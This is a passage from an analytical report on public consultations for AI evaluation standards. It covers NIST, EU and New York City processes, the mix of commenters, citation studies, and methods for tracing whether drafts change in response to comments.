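# Do public consultations change technical standards for evaluating AI?

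## What are these consultations, and what do they decide?

In a public consultation on AI evaluation, an agency or standards body asks outsiders to comment on how to test AI systems before it finalises a standard. This report uses "standard" broadly, to mean any published document, binding or voluntary, that sets out how to test, measure or report on an AI system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency inside the Department of Commerce, has run a series of these consultations since 2021. The European Commission ran one for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI, and New York City ran one for a rule on auditing hiring software.

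Many of the decisions in these texts are about details, such as whether a model gets one attempt at a question or ten. These details can change a result substantially, and a customer or regulator who sees only the final score cannot tell that they have.

### What evaluating an AI system involves

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that software gives to a model and then scores. A model that answers 870 of 1,000 chemistry questions correctly scores 87%. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.1 percentage points, so a rival model at 88% has not clearly done better. NIST acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its January 2026 notice for the draft AI 800-2, that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective. It recommends them mainly where time, expertise or resources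 are short. In a related document, AI 800-3, NIST argues that results are statistically sounder when evaluators analyse them with an explicit statistical model.

In a red-team test, people act as attackers. Ten security specialists might each spend forty hours trying to get a chatbot to write working malware, then record which approaches succeeded and how long each took. If they fail, that is weak evidence that the model is secure unless the report also includes the testers' skill, time and level of access.

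An uplift study asks whether a model helps people do a task better than they otherwise could. Take 100 novices and a difficult laboratory-planning exercise. Half may use a search engine, and the other half may use a search engine and the model. If 20 of the first 50 succeed and 30 of the second 50, the uplift is 20 percentage points. That difference is an estimate of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. With groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 point to 39, so a standard that fixes a minimum number of participants also fixes how much a study can show. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft about this method until February 22, 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's term for AI since September 2026.)

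A bias audit compares outcomes across groups of people. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a hiring tool advances 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75.

### Rules, guidance, codes and formal standards

These methods appear in texts with very different legal weight. A binding rule creates duties that an authority can enforce. New York City, for example, has a binding rule for employers who use certain automated hiring tools. It specifies the calculations that the audit required by city law must include.

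Companies are free to ignore voluntary guidance, even when the law requires an agency to write it. Congress ordered NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to managing the risks of AI systems, but a hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026) describes the framework as voluntary.

A code of practice describes a way to comply with a binding law. The EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI models and put them on the market, to evaluate any model that poses systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act says little about how to do this. In *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) explain that the non-binding code fills in the practical measures, 40 of them in the final version. Meta refused to sign the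 code, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

Formal standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose committees draw on companies, researchers and public authorities. The EU can give some of these standards "harmonised" status, which means that a company that follows them is legally presumed to meet the matching part of the law. Marcelin and Apraxine expect such standards to supplement the code within a few years. In the United States, NIST describes the approach to standards as led by the private sector, and its 2026 report on AI standards includes testing methods and metrics among the areas of urgent need.

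Voluntary texts still matter because buyers, legislators and regulators can give them legal or practical force. Public purchasing is the most direct route. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support AI evaluation at the procurement stage, and the benchmark notice specifically asks procurement specialists for comments. A private buyer can also write a guideline into a contract, which gives the supplier a contractual duty to follow it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 offers companies a defence that can rest on substantial compliance with NIST's framework for generative AI. The European Commission may approve the code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity across the EU. *To establish artificial intelligence standards, metrics, and evaluation tools* (2026), a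 U.S. Senate bill with sponsors from both parties, would give work of this kind a basis in statute, though its introduction in February 2026 doesn't mean it will pass.

The NIST unit that tests advanced models has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that the Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page calls "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order instructing the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", as quoted in Hendrix (2026), *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* The unit is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).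 According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *Trump Administration*, the order does not change historical documents or the statutory definition of AI, so anyone tracing a consultation has to search under both terms.

NIST (2025) introduced CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial systems, and that wording remains on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page after the latest change. Companies therefore have a standing channel to the drafters that does not depend on any comment period, though this contact does not necessarily give them influence.

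### How a body consults

A request for information is a US agency's call for views before any draft exists. NIST began work on its risk framework this way in 2021. Respondents can shape a document's scope more easily at this stage than later, but their effect is hard to trace because there is no earlier text to compare with the first draft.

The most familiar form of consultation is a request for comments on a draft. For the benchmark draft, NIST allowed 60 days and accepted comments by email in any format, including marked-up copies. It asked which practices were missing, which were well established and which were only emerging, what was wrong or unclear, and when another kind of evaluation would work better. NIST also allowed 60 days, from August to October, for comments on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a separate draft about fitting evaluations to particular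 applications. The comment period for the uplift draft is 90 days.

Working groups involve outsiders for longer. The European Commission chose independent experts to write the code and had them revise it over several rounds of feedback. The Commission counted nearly 1,400 participants in the first round. European standards bodies instead run their main consultation, called an enquiry, through national organisations. Each organisation collects comments in its own country, then submits them with a vote on the draft.

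The public cannot comment on some evaluation methods because they are classified. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that a June 2026 order gave NIST, the National Security Agency and other bodies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced AI.

### The duty to answer

Whether a body has to reply to comments depends first on the legal status of the text. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs US federal agencies, requires an agency that proposes a binding rule to publish a notice, take comments, consider them and issue a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. It does not expressly require a reply. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) traces how the courts added that requirement. Judges in the 1970s reasoned that an agency that left vital questions unanswered had not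 decided rationally. The Supreme Court went further in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), describing a procedural duty under the Act to "consider and respond to significant comments".

Levin concedes that a duty to consider comments does not logically entail a duty to respond. An official can read a comment carefully, reject it and write nothing. The defence of the courts' reading is practical, because a written answer gives judges and the public some way to check that the agency considered the comment. The requirement to respond also helps anyone asking whether comments change texts, since the agency has to put its reasons on the record.

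Agencies have no such general duty for voluntary guidance. The *Administrative Procedure Act* exempts "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy" from the notice requirement, and the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* treats guidance documents as exempt. When NIST asks for comments on a voluntary draft, it therefore usually does so by choice, and it can decide what to do with them. For the benchmark draft, NIST said it did not plan to publish the feedback, although the emails might be subject to public disclosure.

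There is a reasonable case for leaving guidance this free. Parrillo (2018), a legal scholar, told a House committee that full comment procedures use so many resources that an agency forced to follow them may stop stating its policy at all, which would be the worst result for transparency. The opposing concern, stated in a 2019 executive order (available on GovInfo), is that guidance can carry an implicit threat of enforcement even with a disclaimer. This concern applies less to NIST, which does not police AI companies, than to a regulator that can fine the firms it advises.

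Rules and guidance overlap somewhat in how agencies handle public comments. OMB's *Final Bulletin for Agency Good Guidance Practices* (2007), from the White House budget office, sets procedures for significant guidance documents, and Levin notes that it requires agencies to invite comments on "economically significant" ones and post responses. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking*, from the congressional audit office, finds that agencies often request comments on binding rules they have expedited but do not always respond. The National Law Review reports that an October 2025 budget-office memo treats public comment as unnecessary for some deregulatory actions, where the argument for repeal is purely legal.

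The federal duty is also limited to federal agencies. New York City's agencies follow the city's procedural law, and EU institutions and standards bodies follow their own procedures. None of the AI texts in the table below is a binding federal rule, so none falls under the duty that *Mortgage Bankers* describes. When their drafters explain how they handled comments, they do so by choice or under some other procedure.

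### What counts as a technical change

A technical change alters what an evaluator must or should do. It may change what is tested, as when a draft limited to chemical weapons adds cyberattacks, or how the test is done. In the uplift example, if the comparison group had no search engine and only 5 of its 50 members succeeded, the measured uplift would rise from 20 points to 50, even with the same model and the same 30 successes in the other group.

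Changes to thresholds and formulas can matter just as much. The hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.75 would fail a test that required 0.80 but pass one that required 0.70. A change in reporting alters what readers learn without changing the test, for example by requiring an evaluator to disclose the number of attempts behind a benchmark score. Finally, a change can affect the force of a provision. Replacing "must" with "should", for example, turns a red-team test before release from a requirement into advice. This matters even in a voluntary text, because a contract that adopts the text will usually keep its "must" or "should".

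Rewording alone does not count as a technical change. Changes to definitions need more care, because a narrower definition of "automated tool" may look like rewording but remove whole products from the audit. A technical change that follows a consultation may also have some other cause, so the strength of the evidence linking the two needs separate judgement. That evidence can range from a drafter's own explanation of the change to nothing that links it to the consultation.

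### The processes and their records

| Process and dates | Body | Legal force | Drafts | Comments and responses published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework, 2021–2023 | NIST | Voluntary | Two, after a request for information and a concept paper | Comments yes; no individual responses |
| Standards supporting the EU AI Act, from 2021 | CEN and CENELEC | Voluntary; harmonised standards give a presumption of compliance | Normally one enquiry draft per standard | Comments and responses circulate within the committee |
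| Bias-audit rule, 2022–2023 | New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | Binding | Two | Comments yes; a summary of changes in place of individual responses |
| Misuse-risk guidance (AI 800-1), 2024–2025 | NIST, through the AI Safety Institute | Voluntary | Two | Not established |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2024–2025 | Independent experts chosen by the European Commission | Non-binding code under a binding law | Three, then the final text | Not established |
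| Benchmark guidance (AI 800-2), January 2026 | NIST, through CAISI | Voluntary | One | No plan to publish comments |
| Evaluation framework (AI 200-2), August 2026 | NIST | Voluntary | One | Not established |
| Uplift guidance (SP 2400-801), November 2026 | NIST, through CAISSI | Voluntary | One | Comment period open until February 22, 2027 |

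## Who submits comments, and what evidence do they bring?

Businesses and their trade associations sent about half of the comments on the two drafts of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Individuals sent a little over a quarter, and universities sent 7 out of 165. In some US consultations on broader questions about AI policy, individuals outnumber organisations several times over, but most of these individuals write less than two pages. A recent study of 40 consultations excludes comments that short.

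### The commenters on NIST's risk framework

NIST posted the comments on each draft under the commenters' names. *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) has 90 entries from 89 commenters, because the policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) appears twice. *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* has 76.

| Type of commenter | First draft | Second draft | On both lists |
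|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 27 (30%) | 26 (34%) | 11 |
| Trade associations | 14 (16%) | 13 (17%) | 11 |
| Civil society | 12 (13%) | 11 (14%) | 1 |
| Universities | 4 (4%) | 3 (4%) | 2 |
| Government bodies | 6 (7%) | 3 (4%) | 2 |
| Individuals | 26 (29%) | 20 (26%) | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 76 | 30 |

Some of these labels are judgement calls. "Civil society" here covers nonprofits, think tanks and professional societies such as ACM. People who gave no employer count as individuals, even experts like the MIT professor Aleksander Madry. Two or three people who wrote together count as one individual. A research centre inside a university counts as a university.

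Some organisations are harder to classify because they are only partly commercial. Kaiser Permanente, a health-care group with nonprofit parts, and OpenAI, which a nonprofit controlled at the time, count as companies. Mozilla, a foundation that owns a software company, counts as civil society, as do two entries whose names don't show what kind of organisation they are ("Open Research Lab" and "Responsible AI"). On the second list, an employee who gave the name of the software company Monitaur counts as a company, and a Korean telecommunications standards body counts as a trade association. The Center for Inclusive Change and a community within the Japan Deep Learning Association count as civil society. Depending on how these cases are classified, the combined share of companies and trade associations is between 44% and 49% for the first draft, and between 47% and 54% for the second.

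The groups differ much more in how many commenters returned for the second draft. Eleven of the 14 trade associations on the first list commented again, compared with three of the 26 individuals and one of the 12 civil society organisations, the Bipartisan Policy Center. Returning commenters have an advantage because they can check whether the new draft includes what they asked for and, if not, ask again. Trade associations probably return more often because they employ staff to follow documents like these and can spread the cost over their members, though the lists alone are not enough to confirm this.

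The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Innocence Project, which works for wrongly convicted people, appear on the second list but not the first. Unless these civil liberties groups had answered NIST's earlier requests, they first commented when the framework already had a structure.

The number of names is also a poor measure of how many independent commenters there were. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind both commented on the second draft. The App Association and the Connected Health Initiative, which it runs, both commented on both drafts. By contrast, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce is one entry but represents a very large number of firms.

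Some of the companies and trade groups that comment know a lot about evaluation and also gain business if a standard calls for more of it. The second list includes BABL AI and Holistic AI, which sell audits of AI systems, and TIC Council Americas, which represents testing and certification firms.

### Broader questions bring in individuals

In February 2025 the White House asked what a national AI Action Plan should contain, and later published 10,068 responses. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) sorted the responses with a language model and corrected some errors by hand. They counted 16 from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "civil society", and discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague.

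The civil society category includes individuals, universities, governments, every trade association and any large company outside the technology sector, and on those figures it outnumbered technology companies by 35 to 1. A response from JPMorgan Chase or the U.S. Chamber of Commerce counts as civil society. The three main categories therefore don't show what share of responses came from business, and the 9,318 civil society responses are best read as coming from everyone except technology companies and their investors.

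Respondents chose whether to comment, and people with a grievance had more reason to do so, so Carvão and colleagues go too far in calling the responses "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI". In one group of 463 responses strongly opposed to AI, a dominant complaint was that developers had trained their models on copyrighted creative work.

Their closer reading of 45 responses shows that a commenter's type is a poor guide to what it asks for. Anthropic wanted the government to require developers to test for critical national security risks if there is evidence of them. IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to mandatory third-party audits, and the venture capital firm True Ventures opposed impact assessments imposed by states. A simple count would put all three under "business", so a majority of business commenters does not necessarily mean a majority for weaker testing.

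*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three countries, and in the US case individuals also sent most of the comments. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Department of Commerce, asked for comments on open AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It received 326, of which 241 (74%) came from individuals, 30 from companies and 9 from trade associations. Many people who build with open models had a direct stake in the outcome, and the anonymous commenters in particular argued strongly for keeping such models open.

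Australia received 510 submissions on a 2023 discussion paper about responsible AI and published 447. Individuals sent 36% of the published ones, and companies and trade associations together sent about 30%. (These percentages come from the paper's table, whose counts add up to 447. Its text gives different percentages for some Australian groups.) Colombia received 73 responses to its draft AI roadmap in 2024, including 42 from academia, 18 from the private sector and 1 from someone classed as an individual. The Colombian form asked mainly about the person responding, and Aaronson and Moreno could not reliably match comments to organisations, so some of those academics may have been writing for themselves.

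These three consultations are evidence of who responds to governments about AI in general, since none of them was about how to run a test. The mix of respondents depends on the question. NIST's framework drafts drew far fewer comments than the Action Plan, and a much larger share of them came from organisations.

### The 2026 filings on AI agents

A later NIST consultation relates more closely to evaluation. In January 2026, the agency's AI centre issued a request for information on the security of AI agents, systems that can take actions such as running code or making purchases. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) listed "evaluation and assessment measurements and methods" among the work that responses might inform, and set a March 9 deadline.

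More than 930 organisations and individuals responded, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a roundup for the Tech Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) report "over 80" substantive comments. They list 71 filers: 39 companies, 13 trade associations, 6 civil society organisations, 5 university groups, 1 government agency and 7 that are hard to classify. Companies and trade associations therefore make up at least 52 of the 71, or 73%.

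That share also depends on a few choices. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) describes the Forum as "an industry-supported non-profit", but it counts here as a trade association because it draws on its member firms' expertise. The bigger problem is that the list contains only filings that Wallsten and Oh Lam found noteworthy, not the whole docket (the public file that holds an agency's notice, the comments on it and the outcome). It omits Future of Life Institute's *NIST RFI Response*, for example. The 73% therefore describes the selection fairly but is only a rough guide to the rest of the docket.

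Commenters offered several kinds of evidence. Two policy research groups cited studies in which attackers got past a model's defences more than 90% of the time. Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent, gave an engineering argument for running agents in virtual machines. Containers, the usual alternative, share the core of the host computer's operating system, so a fault there can expose everything on the machine. Docusign described a scenario in which an agent renews a million-dollar contract without anyone checking.

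Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that are 99.9% to 99.999% reliable. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, an evaluator needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and for 99.999%, about 300,000. If NIST adopted the higher figure as a target, many evaluators could not run enough trials to demonstrate it directly.

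The same comments also reflect commercial interests. Okta, Twilio and GoDaddy all want agents to have digital identities that other systems can verify, and Wallsten and Oh Lam note that several filers are promoting their own designs as the foundation. The design NIST chooses could become the default that every competitor has to build for.

Even so, they think capture is unlikely for now. Capture means that a regulator steadily serves the industry's interests instead of the public's. They reason that the filers work at many different layers of the market, from models to identity checks to monitoring, and that no layer is concentrated enough for one firm to define the framework. This is a good argument against capture by one firm but a weaker one against capture by the industry as a whole, because competing firms can still want the same thing from NIST. The trade associations in this docket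 made the same request, for voluntary, flexible guidance, and Cybersecurity Dive quotes one of them, TechNet, warning against "overly rigid or premature mandates".

NIST's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents create new security threats and that existing security practices need adapting. If the full docket resembles the selection of 71, this agreement is largely among firms that sell or use agents. They may well be right, but they would also sell the adapted practices.

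### How much evidence commenters cite

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what commenters cite. The researchers searched federal notices for AI terms and kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. The study therefore omits consultations that agencies dropped without a response.

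The 40 dockets held 13,698 comments. The researchers excluded 10,452 because their attachments were shorter than two pages. Individuals submitted 8,327 of these, and nearly all of the other 2,125 were form letters. The researchers also removed duplicates and files without usable text, which left 2,664 comments, fewer than one in five of the original total. Companies submitted 709 of the remaining comments (27%), more than any other group.

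The filter reverses which group appears largest. Before it was applied, individuals sent at least 61% of all comments. One consultation may explain much of that share, since the researchers took some comments from the government site that hosts the 10,068 Action Plan responses. Earlier research suggests that very short comments rarely contain much substance, which is a reason to exclude them. But the study then describes only people who write at length, and a company's lawyers are more likely to do that than an illustrator worried about work.

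A language model extracted 26,540 citations from the remaining comments. On a sample the researchers labelled by hand, about 80% of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found 81% to 90% of the citations in the sample. More than half of the 26,540 citations were to websites, about a fifth each were to research articles and government documents, and 6% were to legal sources.

Long comments naturally cite more, so the comparison between groups has to allow for length. Leaving out its adjustments for individual organisations and dockets, the study's model is:

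log(expected citations) = 1.39 + group effect + 1.26 × (log word count − average log word count)

Companies are the baseline, with a group effect of zero, so a company comment of typical length has an expected e^1.39, or about 4, citations. The group effect for universities is 0.876, so a university comment of the same length has e^0.876, or about 2.4, times as many expected citations, which is between 9 and 10. Compared with companies, the expected number is 2.3 times as high for civil society, 2.2 times for government bodies, 1.7 times for trade associations and 0.6 times for individuals. Doubling the length of a comment also multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4, so a company comment would need to be roughly twice as long as a university comment to have the same expected number.

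The 95% confidence intervals for these ratios are wide, at 1.7 to 3.3 for universities and 1.8 to 3.0 for civil society. The study therefore doesn't show which of the two cites more, but it gives some confidence that both cite more than companies do.

Companies differ most from universities and civil society organisations in how often they cite research. In comments of equal length, universities cite research articles about eight times as often as companies do, and civil society organisations more than three times as often. Trade associations do not differ from companies in how often they cite research, but they cite legal sources more than three times as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies writing from experience and associations supplying the legal argument. The table for this analysis lists 26 dockets, not 40, so the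 analysis may not cover the whole collection.

More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own work at least once. Companies did not stand out, as the differences between groups were not statistically reliable. But 38 commenters account for 55% of all self-citations: 13 civil society organisations, 10 companies, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

Preprints, which researchers release before peer review, made up 42% of commenters' citations to research articles, again with no reliable difference between groups. Journals or conferences had published 44% of the distinct preprints by the time of the study. Some of the rest are recent and may still be published, so the 44% figure doesn't measure quality.

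When companies cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprint form, compared with 39% for universities. This result rests on only 117 company self-citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as a lead for further study. In their discussion, they also describe companies as the group that most often refers to its own research. This contradicts their table, where 40% of the research that universities cite is their own, compared with 16% for companies.

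### Why citations are not influence

The study does not measure whether any of these citations influenced an agency's decision. Many of the 40 dockets have not produced a regulation, so there was no outcome to compare their comments with. The study also does not examine how commenters used each source. It counts a paper once whether a comment bases its whole argument on that paper or mentions it in passing.

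A citation count also misses the evidence that companies are best placed to provide. Suppose a developer writes that its red team broke a safeguard in 30 of 200 attempts and describes the method. That adds no citations, but it might help someone drafting a red-team standard more than ten published papers would. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, which Tran and colleagues cite, respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations, and a comment can include both without citing anything. However, readers outside the agency can check a published paper much more easily than a company's account of its own tests.

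Comparing comments at equal length leaves out their volume, which matters to one theory of how companies gain control over regulators. Under this theory, known as information capture, companies send so much complex material that nobody else can keep up. The raw counts partly address this gap. Company comments contained 748 citations to research articles, against 1,302 from civil society and 1,146 from universities, so companies were not flooding these dockets with research, though they could still have flooded them with other technical detail.

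Tran and colleagues interpret their results to mean that civil society groups act as "honest brokers", who widen the options in front of an agency, while companies act as "issue advocates", who narrow them. The data are not enough to support this interpretation because they do not record which options a comment supports. A campaign group can, for example, cite thirty papers that all support the same conclusion. The study does establish that independent groups give agencies more material to check, at least when they write at length.

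### Who is missing

Insurers, a large health-care provider and makers of medical imaging equipment appear on NIST's framework lists, but no labour union or patients' organisation appears on either. Job applicants, patients and other people on whom AI systems are used mostly reach these consultations through a few rights groups, if at all.

Long consultations are easier for large companies to answer because they can give the job to a policy team, which small companies usually cannot do. The 2024 request on open models had 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions. At an hour for each sub-question, a full answer would take more than a week of unpaid work. Aaronson and Moreno found that most respondents answered only a few questions, and that some seemed confused by how many there were and how detailed they were. In the agent security docket, the App Association raised a related concern that guidance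 written with the largest firms in mind could shut out small developers.

Comment periods are often short as well. The open-models request was open for 36 days. Colombia allowed nine, starting two days after it released the draft, and did not attach the draft to its call for comments. It published the final roadmap six days after the deadline, which left little time to use the comments. NIST usually gives longer, but not always. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft on attacks against machine-learning systems, with comments due by December 18. Those 39 days are workable for a security team that already follows the subject, but a volunteer group may need that long to find out that the draft exists and agree on what to say.

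The wording of the notices further narrows the range of commenters. The draft taxonomy of attacks is intended for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. In its request on agent security, NIST (2026) sought input from "AI agent deployers, developers, and computer security researchers, among others" and encouraged examples from their experience with agents. The request doesn't exclude people whose only experience with agents is that one rejected their insurance claim, but nothing in its wording suggests that NIST wants to hear from them.

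For some texts, it is reasonable to rely on comments from experts. A person with no security background is unlikely to improve a classification of attacks, and a thousand general complaints about AI would take reviewers' time away from the few comments that could. But evaluation standards also contain choices that are not purely technical, such as which harms to test for and how large a gap between groups is acceptable. People who live with the results have knowledge relevant to those choices. For example, a blind applicant may be the first to notice that a hiring test does not work with a screen reader, even if they have no view on how to calculate an impact ratio.

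Better outreach might bring in more people, though the evidence is weak. Australia kept its consultation open for about two months and held a virtual town hall and 11 roundtables. These events had 549 participants in total, slightly more than the number of written submissions. Australia also received more written responses than the US request did, from a much smaller population. But the government did not release the attendees' names, so Aaronson and Moreno could not tell whether the events reached new people or the same organisations again. The consultation also overlapped with the report of an official inquiry into "Robodebt", a scheme in which the Australian government used an algorithm to claim welfare debts unlawfully. That scandal may have done more than the town hall to motivate Australians to take part.

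## How can a change be traced to a comment?

To trace a change to a comment, a researcher compares the text before and after the consultation, one instruction at a time, and looks for evidence that a commenter's request caused a particular difference. Counting commenters and their citations doesn't show what the drafters did with them. Comparing the texts is mostly patient clerical work, but evidence of cause is harder to find, and for many changes there is none.

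### Comparing the two versions

The first step is to split both versions into provisions that each contain one instruction. "Evaluators should run every question five times and must report the average" contains two, because the drafters could change either half without changing the other. Leahey (2026), in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, argues that individual instructions are the right unit because they are what people have to act on. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, a study of rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), point out that a 200-page proposal can contain hundreds of them. Their software finds instructions mainly by looking for words such as "must", "shall" and "may". The same word list would miss many of the instructions in a NIST guideline, because voluntary guidance relies heavily on "should".

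The researcher then pairs each old provision with its successor, if it has one, and records it as unchanged, modified or dropped. Provisions without a predecessor are new. Pairing requires judgment. If the drafters move a requirement to another chapter and rephrase it, one researcher may record a modified provision and another may record one dropped and one added. Leahey found that only a third of proposed obligations survive in the final rule. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of federal rulemaking, found that 57% survive. Fan and Yao's software classed only 210 of 12,243 EPA obligations as dropped, a survival rate of 98%. The three studies cover different rules, but gaps this wide probably also reflect different criteria for when a heavily edited provision counts as new.

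Software is also poor at separating technical changes from rewording. Changing "five attempts" to "fifty attempts" leaves a sentence almost identical by most measures of similarity, though it makes the test ten times longer. Fan and Yao tested this by asking whether each edit would require a regulated company to behave differently. Their software had classified 58 of 116 heavily commented obligations as "merely edited", but when they read the same 116 themselves, they classified only 15 that way. They rarely disagreed with each other, so the distinction is workable if a person makes it.

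Extracting requests from comments takes judgement too. In one example from Spangher and colleagues, the American Civil Liberties Union commented on a plan to exempt a Homeland Security database from parts of the Privacy Act. Their software turned the comment into five claims, such as that one exemption could stop people from correcting their records. All five are objections, and none offers replacement wording, so a researcher has to infer what change would satisfy the commenter. Vaguer objections are easier to match with almost any later edit.

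To match a request with a change, a researcher has to check that the change affects the provision the comment addressed and moves it in the direction the commenter wanted. In Fan and Yao's data, the EPA revised 62.3% of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3% of those that at least one commenter supported, a difference that could be due to chance. Counting every edit near a comment as a success would therefore credit people who had asked the agency to leave the text alone. The researcher also has to record requests that led to no change, because a success rate can't be calculated without them.

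### Grading the evidence

Each match then gets one of four grades. The examples are invented and start from a draft guideline whose only instruction to evaluators is to "report the model's score".

| Grade | What the evidence shows | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Documented link | The drafters themselves say that the change answers comments | The next draft also asks for the number of attempts, and a note from the drafters explains that commenters wanted this |
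| Shared wording | Distinctive language from a comment appears in the next version | A comment suggests reporting "the spread across same-day reruns", and the next draft uses that phrase |
| Matching request | The requested change appears, but nothing shows that the request caused it | Six commenters ask for a confidence interval, and the next draft requires one without explanation |
| No link | The text changed with no known request, or a request was made and nothing changed | The next draft adds a rule on data storage that nobody mentioned, and a request to publish all test questions gets no result |

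A documented link between a comment and a change is most useful when it is specific. In its 2017 decision on net neutrality, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) cited individual comments by their identification numbers, which is unusual. Drafters more often write "many commenters argued", which leaves readers unable to tell whose argument mattered. Drafters also have a reason to credit comments generously, because a consultation looks more worthwhile if it changed the text. Their statements are still strong evidence of a link, but not proof.

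Wording shared by a comment and a final text is stronger evidence of influence when it is distinctive. "Evaluations should be transparent" could come from anyone. A specific number looks much better, but even a number can mislead, as one of the strongest examples in Spangher and colleagues' study shows. The Federal Aviation Administration proposed a restricted area of airspace that could be active on any weekday with a week's notice. A commenter wrote that the area would be in use on fewer than 36 days a year and argued that temporary restrictions would be better. The final rule limits use to "no more than 36 days per year" but keeps the restricted area, so it didn't adopt the commenter's proposal. The commenter also presented the 36 days as a fact about the plan, so the commenter and the agency may both have taken the number from the same planning document.

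A request that matches a later change is even weaker evidence that the comment caused it. In *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, a chapter of a longer study of US rulemaking, Judge-Lord considers cases where a draft ignores environmental justice, activists raise it, and the final policy addresses it. Judge-Lord writes only that this "may be evidence that public pressure mattered", and the pattern supports little more than that.

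A grade of "no link" doesn't prove that a comment had no effect. A comment may persuade drafters to keep a provision they were about to delete, and the provision will then be identical in both versions. The method therefore misses some real influence, and it can also lead to false claims of influence.

### What can defeat the inference

When many commenters ask for the same change, it can't be credited to any one of them. If twelve organisations ask for a confidence interval and the next draft requires one, removing any single comment would probably have made no difference. The twelve comments may have mattered together, or the organisations may have agreed because confidence intervals are normal practice in statistics, which the drafters presumably knew and could have followed without the comments. An odd request is therefore better evidence of influence than a sensible one. If a comment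 asks for 137 test participants because of an arithmetic mistake, and the next draft requires 137, the number is unlikely to have come from anywhere else.

Drafters may also have made their decision before they read the comments. Richard Thompson Ford, a law professor at Stanford, discussed a possible case in *Do Notice and Comment Periods’ Data Influence Policy Decisions?* (2026). A council of the American Bar Association had sided with repealing its diversity standard for law schools, although most commenters opposed repeal. Ford allowed that the arguments against repeal might have failed to persuade the council, but he suspected that most members had already decided on repeal to placate the Trump administration. An outsider can't tell from the text which explanation is correct. The same problem arises when drafters agree with commenters, because the drafters may have already planned the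 change.

Private contact is harder to rule out, since it often leaves no public record. A company might meet the drafters in March, ask for a change, and repeat the request in a comment in May. The public file would then contain only the comment. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) cites research that documents extensive influence by organised groups both before and during the formal comment stage. If a company uses both routes and gets the change it wanted, the comment may have had no effect.

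A revision may match a comment because the same event influenced both the commenters and the drafters. Suppose researchers show in April that a popular benchmark has leaked into the training data of several models. Commenters cite the finding in May, and the June draft warns against leaked benchmarks. The drafters may have read the research themselves. A change of government can also produce a match, because a new administration may have its own reasons for removing provisions that industry groups opposed. For EPA rules, Fan and Yao list White House review, technical reconsideration inside the agency, legal deadlines and the threat of lawsuits as likely causes of most revisions.

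Finally, commenters may claim too much credit for a change. A trade association has an interest in telling its members that it secured the change, and people who work on a document for months may sincerely overestimate their part in it. Such a claim can help a researcher find the right provision, but the researcher needs to check it against the dated comment and the earlier draft.

### How many requests would have come true anyway?

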